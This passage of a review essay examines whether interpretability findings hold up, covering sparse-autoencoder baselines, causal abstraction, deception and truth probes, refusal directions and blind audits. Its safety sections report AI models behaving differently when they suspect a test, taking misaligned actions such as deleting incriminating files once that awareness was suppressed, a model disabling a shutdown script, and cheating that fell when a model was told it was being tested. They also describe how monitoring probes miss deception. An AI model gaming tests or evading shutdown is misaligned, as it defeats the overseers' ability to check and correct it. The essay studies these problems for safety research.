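*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) compared fully trained dictionaries with three restricted kinds. The first had random directions that never changed. The second had a random, fixed encoder, so training could adjust only each item's activation threshold and direction. In the third, training could turn each direction at most about 37 degrees from its random starting point (a cosine of at least 0.8).

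They used four measures. The first was explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reproduces. The second was an auto-interpretability score. The third, sparse probing, tests whether the single best dictionary item can identify a concept, such as a person's profession. The fourth, causal editing, tests whether changing the items for "Paris" can make the model place the city in Japan while it still answers that people there speak French.

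For one type of sparse autoencoder in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 items of which about 160 were active at a time, they found:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing accuracy, one item | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 72.1% | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 79% | 65.9% | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 57% | 69.2% | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 63.8% | 0.64 |

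Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained dictionaries. On auto-interpretability, the baseline whose directions were kept near their random start scored 0.88, and the fully trained dictionary scored 0.90. But no single baseline matched the trained dictionary on every measure. The headline comparison takes its probing figure from the baseline with random directions and its editing figure from the one whose directions stayed near their random start.

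Some of the gaps are also larger than they look, because a useless dictionary would still score above zero. Guessing gives a probing accuracy of 50%, so the trained dictionary gained 22.1 points over guessing and the random encoder gained 13.8, or 62% as much. The editing score averages whether the targeted fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same. Making no edit would fail the first test and pass the second, for a score of about 0.5, so the dictionary with random directions scored only slightly better than no edit would. In the other two layers tested, one of them in Llama-3-8B, even fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the editing test could hardly distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones there.

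Across all models and layers, the trained dictionaries were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Because each dictionary had only three runs, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the trained dictionaries and the baselines were equally good.

The best-performing baseline was also only partly random. Its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows a cosine of up to 0.6 with a concept unrelated to the starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so each direction had considerable room to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with an unrelated concept, the editing score was still 0.68 and probing accuracy 63.7%. Small adjustments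 to random directions can therefore be quite effective, but those adjustments are learned.

Probing and auto-interpretability depend on when an item is active, which the encoder determines. Two of the three baselines trained the encoder in full, so the random encoder is the stricter baseline for these measures. Only about 30% of its items had an auto-interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained dictionary's average score was 0.90. The results support the limited criticism that Korznikov and colleagues end with: good scores do not show that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts, though the baselines do not show that trained dictionaries find nothing.

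They also tested whether sparse autoencoders recover known concepts. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all the directions were equally common, three types of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One found only 3 of the 3,200. A fourth type, which keeps exactly the same number of features active for every input, recovered 99.9%, so the task was solvable.

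When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth type recovered 43% of the directions, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones. On real activations, the fourth type had no clear advantage over its partly random versions. The artificial concepts occurred independently of one another, unlike real concepts, so the exact recovery rates may not carry over. Still, the experiment shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the true directions.

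### Dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's basic concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, it is complete, and its items cannot be split further. They tested this with eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 items for one layer of GPT-2 small, and with two dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 items for Gemma 2 2B.

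They first moved items from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. An item that improves the reconstruction adds information the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that makes it worse overlaps with items already there, so the same information is counted twice. Items with no close match in the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction, which means that small dictionaries are incomplete. In the GPT-2 dictionary with 1,536 items, 657 had no close match among the 768 items of the smaller one. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary's reconstruction was considerably worse wherever that item was active.

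A different problem with larger dictionaries is that they can learn combinations of features instead of the individual features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six items can describe a blue square with two active items, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine items can have one for each combination, so it needs only one active item. Training rewards having few active items, so it favours the combinations even though they add no information.

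To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 items. The second autoencoder described each direction with about four items from a much smaller dictionary. It split the item for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given explanations of an item's parts, a language model picked the right item out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts don't fully describe the original items.

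For these dictionaries, the evidence overturns the claim that a sparse autoencoder finds a complete list of indivisible concepts. Leask and colleagues leave open whether such a list exists and whether another method could find it. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. That is sensible for a practical tool, but it makes a claim like "the model has a concept of Einstein" depend partly on the researcher's settings. Lin and Liu point out that studies of sparse autoencoders rely on unstated assumptions about completeness and indivisibility. They closely examined ten interpretability papers covering several methods, and none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims.

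### One network, two algorithms

Even a method that finds no structure in random networks may not lead to a single explanation. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the available evidence. Explanations can fail to be identifiable even in a small network for exclusive or, which should answer yes if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

The network has two inputs, x and y. The first layer has three units. Unit a is 1 only if x alone is 1, b is 1 only if y alone is 1, and c is 1 only if both are. The second layer has two units, p = a + b + c and q = c. The network answers yes if p − q is greater than one half.

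| x, y | a | b | c | p | q | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |

A researcher who studies the first layer might conclude that the network detects "x alone" and "y alone", and outputs yes if either is true. A researcher who studies the second layer might conclude that it detects "at least one" and "both", and outputs yes if the first is true and the second is false.

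Activation patching supports both algorithms. To test the first, we run the network on (0, 0) but give a its value from (1, 0). Then p is 1, q is 0 and the answer changes to yes, as predicted. To test the second, we run the network on (1, 1) but give q its value from (1, 0). The answer again changes to yes, as predicted. Every other such patch of a and b, or of p and q, also agrees with the corresponding algorithm. A description of both layers could include both algorithms, but neither researcher would have reason to look for the other algorithm.

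Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same problem in trained networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive or (XOR), and searched through all explanations of certain kinds. Some researchers look for a circuit first and then interpret it. With this approach, many circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Others start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. With that approach, two algorithms passed every intervention test, and each fitted several places in the network.

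These results concern tiny networks and explanations made of logic gates, which made a complete search possible. Larger networks have more parts and so more candidate explanations, but their richer tasks could rule some of those explanations out. The results therefore show that the usual criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, but they do not show that every circuit in a language model has a rival. Méloux, Portet and colleagues also held the behaviour and the kind of explanation fixed, so two accounts at different levels of detail would not count as rivals.

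Whether an explanation is identifiable also depends on how it is tested. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues recommend specifying in advance which interventions an explanation should predict, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. Testing more varied interventions can rule out competing explanations, but permitting more flexible forms of explanation allows more of them to fit.

### When the translation does the work

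The test both algorithms passed comes from the theory of causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, partly to prevent plausible explanations that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. In this theory, an algorithm is an abstraction of a network if changing one of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the matching change inside the network.

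To find the matching change, researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to the algorithm's variables. They then patch the assigned coordinates, convert the result back into activations and run the rest of the network. The score is the share of patches after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. Most studies use only linear maps, such as rotations.

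Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a restriction, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so that no information about the input is lost, and that suitable activations in any layer can produce every possible output.

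An unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. Because each input has its own activations, the map can assign them the values that the algorithm's variables should have for that input. After a patch, it can return activations that make the network give the predicted answer, and the second assumption ensures that such activations exist. A perfect score is therefore no evidence about how the network works, because the map carries out the algorithm and the network only has to produce distinct activations for each input.

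Sutter and colleagues also tested this in practice, using neural networks as flexible maps. They reached 100% with randomly weighted language models on the indirect object task, which the GPT-2 circuit performs. They also found good maps for the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task. In a simpler task, comparing pairs of objects, flexible maps scored above 80% on random networks. With these maps, the first layer no longer fit the algorithms best, as it had seemed to in earlier research.

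The theorem does not apply to studies that use linear maps, because these cannot store an arbitrary codebook. But linear maps may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, and there is good evidence that some networks do this. Linear maps can also mislead, since the patching illusion needs only a single linear direction. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the maps should be.

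They found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect score on the indirect object task as training progressed, which suggests a partial answer. Researchers could report how complex a map has to be to reach that score on the trained network and on random ones. If the trained network needs a much simpler map, the difference is evidence that training moved some of the computation from the map into the network.

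### When these results matter less

A positive result on a random network can be correct. Pythia's trained word embeddings contain information about geography, and random layers above them preserve some of it. It is therefore correct to say that a layer contains this information, but the random baseline is strong evidence against the claim that the layer computes it. Heap and colleagues similarly suggest that a sparse autoencoder may describe a random network accurately, because the network preserves sparse structure from the text.

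This also makes the choice of input important. Heap and colleagues mention a study of chess-playing transformers in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be as rare as many concepts in text. If so, the input has less structure for a random network to pass on, and a method that finds these concepts is more likely to have found something the network learned.

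Even if dictionaries from trained and random networks score similarly on average, some items may be more credible than others. Some items in a trained network's dictionary respond to an abstract concept across many different words, and random networks rarely have counterparts to these. When the average is poor, researchers have reason to test each item before accepting or rejecting it, by checking whether it responds to new examples of the concept and whether changing it alters the model's behaviour as predicted.

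Some uses, such as detecting harmful requests with a sparse autoencoder, don't need a unique explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues accept a practical standard that only requires an explanation to help people predict or control the network. Uniqueness matters more if someone wants to prevent a behaviour by disabling the circuit behind it, because a second circuit may be able to produce the same behaviour.

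## Have interpretability findings about safety held up?

AI developers want to examine a model's internals to learn whether it is lying, recognizes a request as harmful, or suspects it is being tested. Researchers have reported internal evidence of all three. Later work overturned or narrowed most of their explanations of this evidence, though some simple detectors work well on inputs that resemble their training examples.

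### A truth probe without labels

An ordinary probe for truth learns from statements that people have labelled true or false, which is no help with questions that people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a method that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average activation of each group, so that the probe can't simply detect the word "Yes". A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true. If these probabilities are p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text, training minimizes

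loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a model other than truth would satisfy these conditions.

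Across five models and ten datasets, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after correcting for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In one model, a prompt full of wrong answers cut the model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed above 82%. This suggested that the probe had found knowledge stored in the model, regardless of what the model wrote.

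In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. The probe can instead track any feature that divides the questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of words. Its loss is zero, the lowest possible, if it gives the "Yes" text 1 and the "No" text 0 for every question in one group, and the reverse in the other.

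The proof does not show that training would produce such a probe, so they also ran experiments. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the rest, then trained probes on activations from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. Before the words were added, probes could tell positive reviews from negative ones well. Afterwards, their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of them perfectly separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews.

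In a more realistic version, the prompt described an expert called Alice whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a random opinion of each review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the prompt described only her general views, almost half of the CCS probes still learned to predict her opinion on the topic. An instruction-tuned model was more resistant, and gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt repeated the opinion emphatically.

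These results overturn the claim that logical consistency identifies a model's knowledge. Consistency may not have contributed much even in the original experiments, where a standard method that finds the largest variation in the activations was 97–98% as effective. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS relies on knowledge being the most prominent feature left after the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed. That is often true of ordinary prompts, so the reported accuracy is still valid. But a developer who used CCS to check answers nobody could verify would not know whether the probe had found the truth or something like Alice's opinion.

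### Deception probes outside their training setting

Most recent deception probes learn from labelled examples of honest and deceptive answers. Researchers usually score these probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random deceptive example above a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

*Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on a small Qwen model's honest and false answers about 12 facts in one subject, such as geography. The probe also scored 1.000 on science and history. The lies in all three subjects followed the same template, so *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the template rather than a general signal of lying.

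*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five probes on examples from new settings:

| Test examples | What makes an example deceptive | Best probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | The system prompt | 1.000 |
| AI Liar | The system prompt | 0.992 |
| Roleplaying | The content of the answer | 0.706 |

In AI Liar, the honest and deceptive examples contain exactly the same answers after different system prompts, which are the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. A probe can therefore score well by detecting an instruction to lie, and the drop on Roleplaying suggests that these probes did something similar. One probe scored 0.996 on the training setting but only 0.571 on the two new sets combined.

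Larger models may give better results. A probe from Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, scored 0.964 on Roleplaying in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. But the two studies trained their probes separately, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

Good examples of lying are hard to obtain for training a probe, because a false answer is a lie only if the model has the right answer and gives the wrong one to mislead. A model that repeats a common misconception may produce the same words. Farquhar and colleagues note that researchers have no ground truth for what a model knows, as opposed to what they themselves think they know. Telling a model to lie avoids this uncertainty, but the probe can then detect the instruction instead of the lie. Role-play has a similar problem, because the false beliefs or intentions may belong to the character rather than the model. A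 scenario that tempts the model to deceive someone is more realistic, but the model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested.

A detector can therefore score well on a benchmark by finding the wrong thing. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team gives the example of a lie detector that picks up only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could get a top score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) favors probes aimed at particular kinds of deception.

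The claim that these probes detect deception now applies only to deception that resembles their training examples. An alarm can justify a closer look at a conversation, but the lack of one is a poor reason to trust the model, especially in a setting where nobody has tested the probe.

### Refusal and the recognition of harm

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that one direction in a model's activations governs this behaviour. Based on their interventions, they called the direction both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

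In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions in which any single direction can control refusal. The original tests could not have ruled this out. Intervening on one direction also affects every direction that overlaps with it, so even a large effect does not show that the direction is the only one. Wollschläger and colleagues concluded that researchers must also consider nonlinear effects before calling two mechanisms separate.

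Refusing a request also turned out to differ from recognizing it as harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in several languages, describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues in which models represented the two separately. A model could still represent a request as harmful after a manipulative prompt had stopped it from refusing. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that refusal also depends on the persona the model has adopted.

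The evidence still supports the claim that the 2024 direction can control refusal, but it overturns the stronger claim that refusal depends on that direction alone. For someone monitoring a model, how many directions control refusal matters less than the fact that the model represents harm separately from refusal. A model may represent a request as harmful and still answer it, so a monitor that checks only for refusal could miss a warning elsewhere in the activations.

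### Dictionaries against simple probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders with ordinary linear probes for detecting harmful requests, whether or not the model refused them. They used a Gemma model with 9 billion weights. They expected a probe that used only a few of the autoencoder's dictionary items to generalize better, because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

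They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources. The test prompts included new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters without answering it.

| Input to the probe | Training examples | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
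| All the activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One dictionary item | Poor fit | Much worse |
| About 20 dictionary items | Good fit | Clearly worse |

Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the dictionary's reconstructions than on the original activations, so the dictionary had discarded useful information. The dictionary did help the researchers find flaws in their data, such as a tendency for prompts from one source to end in brackets. Correcting these flaws may have helped the linear probes, which could otherwise have relied on them.

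For this task, the results overturn the prediction that a classifier using a few dictionary items would generalize better. What they show about sparse autoencoders is less clear. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that even a perfect dictionary might fail this test, because a classifier using fewer concepts is not guaranteed to generalize better. Smith and colleagues suggested that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case there was no such concept for the dictionary to capture.

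*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a separate study, reports that adding sparse autoencoders to simple methods did not consistently improve probing. Simple methods also matched sparse autoencoders at finding flaws in datasets. After weighing several such failures, the DeepMind team deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders. It kept them as one tool among others and recommended linear probes as a way to monitor models that takes little compute.

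### Suppressing evaluation awareness

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognizes them. Developers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". A model may write that it might be in a test, as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did in 2025, but it may also recognize a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the technical report published with the model, describes an attempt to measure the effect. Researchers identified directions related to evaluation awareness. Some were sparse autoencoder features, such as one labelled "fake or suspicious content". Others came from comparing the model's activations on pairs of contrasting descriptions, such as a test and an ordinary conversation. The researchers then suppressed these directions and reran several tests in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting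 incriminating files.

| Test | Responses that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, ordinary model | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten random dictionary items with the same strength on the synthetic scenarios. This reduced mentions of testing by less and caused no misaligned actions, so the size of the disturbance alone does not explain the result. But with only ten controls, a single direction with a larger effect than all of them has a p-value of 1/11, or 0.09, by the formula used earlier for random networks. The result is stronger than that figure suggests because several directions had an effect, but the researchers had also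 tried many.

A larger problem is that random items may have little to do with the scenario. Suppressing awareness could also weaken something else that matters there, such as attention to ethics. Anthropic thought this was unlikely because the paired descriptions did not mention good or bad behaviour, but could not rule it out. In one example, the modified model deleted the files without visible deliberation, and Anthropic suggested that the intervention might have damaged its reasoning. A closer control would suppress other concepts active in the same scenarios.

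Anthropic also checked, without intervening, whether the awareness-related items predicted misaligned behaviour in 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that did not mention a test, the items predicted it slightly better than chance, so they explain only a small part of the variation.

The card concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness. But even in the most effective experiment on the synthetic scenarios, the model misbehaved less often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of cases. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the result more strongly, saying that the tests measured evaluation awareness instead of alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in a review of the model, argued that awareness was not the main reason for the better results, because the model had also improved in situations it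 could not have distinguished from real use.

The result also doesn't show that the model was strategically deceiving its testers. Anthropic pointed out that recognizing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

### Later models and outside reviews

The effect of suppressing awareness of being tested varied in later Claude models. Tim Hua, an outside researcher who had worked on similar experiments, noted that suppressing it in Claude Opus 4.5 reduced mentions of testing but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic had stopped training on prompts that resembled its synthetic tests, and Hua tentatively suggested that the new model relied less on thoughts of being tested as a reminder to behave well.

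Less reassuringly, suppression may have stopped the model from mentioning the test without removing its suspicion. Hua recommended reducing the mentions to zero, but a commenter replied that this might still affect only what the model writes. Results from the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, showed that this concern was realistic. Mowshowitz reports that the intervention reduced stated awareness without much effect on unstated awareness, and modestly increased cooperation with harmful instructions. Anthropic suggested that the increase might have occurred because the model is more willing to help with misuse in real deployment than in tests, or because suspicion of a test is part of how it recognizes misuse anywhere.

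By 2026, Anthropic's system cards regularly reported internal evidence of evaluation awareness. The June card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes internal representations that largely distinguish tests from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic used an AI investigator with interpretability tools to read the model's internal activity, and a judge to score each test transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of the test to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

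In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the pseudonymous reviewer cheema objected that the card barely estimates how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This is a serious gap, because the 43% figure is a causal claim based on a judge's reading of the evidence. Suppressing awareness in the same transcripts and counting how many choices change would test that claim directly.

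A small outside experiment did measure behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice added a line to one test's prompt saying that the test was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. Peralice called the work very tentative, and telling a model that it is being tested is not the same as the model suspecting it on its own. Still, the result shows that telling this model can strongly affect its behaviour in at least one setting.

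Measures of evaluation awareness also disagree. A review of *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that one measure rose compared with earlier models while another fell. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the judges come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal representation of testing does not necessarily predict whether the model will mention being tested.

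Researchers lack a reliable record of when a model recognized a test, just as they lack one of when it lied. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a partial solution, a model trained to leave a marker in its output whenever it recognizes a test. Researchers can check internal measures against these markers, but they would still have to show that a measure validated on this model works on an ordinary one.

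The claim that models represent the difference between tests and real use has so far held up. The claim that this representation makes them behave better has been narrowed because the effect depends on the model and the test. Developers already act on evidence that models are aware of being tested. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model mentioned the test so often that the company did not trust the results to represent real behaviour, according to a passage quoted by Willison. Anthropic included the experiments on Sonnet 4.5 in the assessment where it called the model very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet released. In contrast, Anthropic cited incidents in cybersecurity tests when it raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from very low to low in 2026.

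### Judging interpretability by its usefulness

The DeepMind team treated the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as a model for the whole field. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a real safety goal and measuring progress on a proxy task, which is a related task with a clear result. The team regretted spending much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, because nobody knew how accurate a dictionary had to be to be useful. On Sonnet 4.5, dictionary items did not outperform the simpler directions made from paired descriptions.

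The team also recommends trying the easiest methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of mathematics problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. This test could have shown that their explanation was wrong, and it required no access to the model's activations.

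Critics disagree about what should follow from this. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the field has produced almost no returns and should receive fewer resources. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh argues instead that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a metric. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

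Proxy tasks are a good way to choose tools, but, as with training methods, success does not show why a tool works. The explanation matters when the inputs change, because it is then the main basis for predicting whether a tool, such as a filter for harmful requests, will still work. The DeepMind team accepts part of this point. It recommends testing on new kinds of data and counting successful prediction from an explanation as a proxy task too.

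### Blind audits

Blind audits get around the lack of reliable labels by creating a case with a known answer. In a 2025 study, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and other researchers found it without being told what it was. The DeepMind team counts the extraction of a hidden goal among the successes of sparse autoencoders. This is stronger evidence than a plausible description of a model's internal features, because a wrong answer from the auditors would have been obvious.

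The audit is weaker evidence that interpretability was necessary. Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds texts by their meaning, had also done well on the training data. He took this as a sign that the task needed interpretability less than he had thought. The search's success might matter less to outside auditors, who often have no access to the training data.

A planted objective may also be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training. The DeepMind team considers specially constructed models artificial enough that studies of them need a convincing link to a real safety problem. The claim that auditors can uncover a hidden objective still stands for models like the one in the study. Anthropic has recommended making audits of a model's internals a standard part of safety testing before release. The blind audit gives some reason to take a positive finding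 from such a test seriously. An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret until researchers have planted many different objectives and counted how often auditors miss them.

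## How often do explanations fail, and how far should that lower trust in a new one?

Nobody knows how often explanations of neural networks fail. Most of the well-known ones that researchers have retested needed some revision, but well-known cases are a biased sample. The record is still useful as a rough starting point for how much to trust a new explanation, and evidence about that explanation can raise or lower that trust.

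### The cases so far

The two tables below cover only mechanistic explanations that have faced a test they could have failed, published separately from the original claim. The first date is the year someone proposed the explanation or stated it influentially, and the second is the year of the main challenge. The four verdicts mean the same as before, except that an explanation counts as overturned if it failed in the networks where researchers tested it, since nobody can test every network.

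| Explanation of a training method or network design | Proposed | Challenged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization reduces covariate shift | 2015 | 2018 | Overturned |
| Batch normalization smooths the loss | 2018 | 2021 | Narrowed |
| Batch normalization helps by allowing higher learning rates | 2018 | 2021 | Narrowed |
| Adam resists heavy-tailed noise | 2019 | 2023 | Overturned |
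| Adam copes better with rare words | 2024 | 2026 | Narrowed |
| Adam copes better with unlike parts of a network | 2024 | 2026 | Narrowed |
| Warmup compensates for Adam's unreliable early averages | 2019 | 2019 | Weakened |
| Weight decay limits complexity | 1991 | 2017 | Narrowed |
| Contrastive learning increases mutual information | 2018 | 2019 | Overturned |
| Verifiable rewards work by identifying correct answers | 2024 | 2025 | Narrowed |
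| Dropout stops units from depending on one another | 2012 | 2023 | Narrowed |
| Residual connections keep gradients from vanishing | 2015 | 2015 | Narrowed |
| Flat minima generalize better | 1997 | 2017 | Narrowed |
| Distillation passes on similarities between classes | 2015 | 2020 | Narrowed |
| Careful initialization preserves the size of signals | 2010 | – | Standing |
| LSTM memory cells keep gradients from vanishing | 1997 | – | Standing |
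| Loss scaling keeps small gradients from rounding to zero | 2017 | – | Standing |

| Explanation from interpretability research | Proposed | Challenged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks combine shuffles by multiplying matrices | 2023 | 2024 | Narrowed |
| Small networks combine shuffles by testing cosets | 2024 | 2024 | Narrowed |
| Induction heads produce most in-context learning | 2022 | 2025 | Narrowed |
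| A 26-head circuit identifies the indirect object | 2022 | 2024 | Narrowed |
| Logical consistency singles out what a model knows | 2022 | 2023 | Overturned |
| Refusal depends on one direction alone | 2024 | 2025 | Overturned |
| Awareness of being tested improves a model's behaviour | 2025 | 2025 | Narrowed |

These rules exclude explanations that researchers still dispute, such as the claim that clipping causes the gains from random rewards. They also exclude claims about what a probe or a sparse autoencoder has found, unless they include an explanation of how the network uses what was found or why the method works.

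This section introduces four of the revised explanations. Dropout was supposed to reduce overfitting by stopping units from depending on one another, but *Dropout Reduces Underfitting* (2023) reported that using it only early in training also helps networks that underfit. A common explanation of residual connections, which are shortcuts between layers, is that they keep gradients from vanishing. But the 2015 paper that introduced residual networks found that very deep networks without shortcuts trained badly even when batch normalization kept their gradients from vanishing. Flat minima, solutions around which the loss rises slowly, were supposed to generalize better. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (2017) showed that rescaling the weights can make such a solution arbitrarily sharp without changing the network's outputs, so the explanation needs a measure of flatness that rescaling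 does not affect. Knowledge distillation trains one network to copy another's output probabilities, which were supposed to help by teaching it how similar the classes are. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (2020) found that a student could improve even with a teacher much less accurate than itself.

The explanation of initialization passed a demanding test. Each unit adds up n inputs, so if the random starting weights have variance s, a layer multiplies the average squared signal by about n × s. A variance of 1/n therefore keeps the signal steady. Units that turn negative values into zero lose half the squared signal at each layer, so they need a variance of 2/n. With 1/n, the squared signal would shrink by a factor of 2³⁰, or about a billion, over 30 layers. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) tried both settings on a 30-layer network, which learned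 with 2/n but stalled with 1/n.

The other two standing explanations also made specific predictions. An LSTM is a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries information forward in a memory cell. If the cell helps by keeping gradients from shrinking toward zero over long sequences, then setting it to retain information at the start of training should help, and a 2015 comparison of such networks found that it did. Loss scaling multiplies the loss by a large constant so that very small gradients don't round to zero in low-precision arithmetic. If that is why it works, networks trained in bfloat16, a number format that can represent much smaller values, shouldn't need it, and they generally don't.

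In all three cases, the mediator is easy to measure, and the explanation predicts when the method will be unnecessary or will fail. Nguyen gives a related example in which theories of infinitely wide networks correctly predicted how the best learning rate changes with network size. Three or four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest giving more credit to an explanation that predicts a result before anyone has seen it.

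Of the 24 explanations in the tables, 15 were narrowed, 5 overturned and 1 weakened, so the most common mistake was to claim too wide a scope. A reader of a new finding should first question whether it extends beyond the networks and inputs tested, and only then whether it is wrong altogether. But narrowing is also the easiest verdict to reach, because a single clear exception is enough.

### Has anyone counted?

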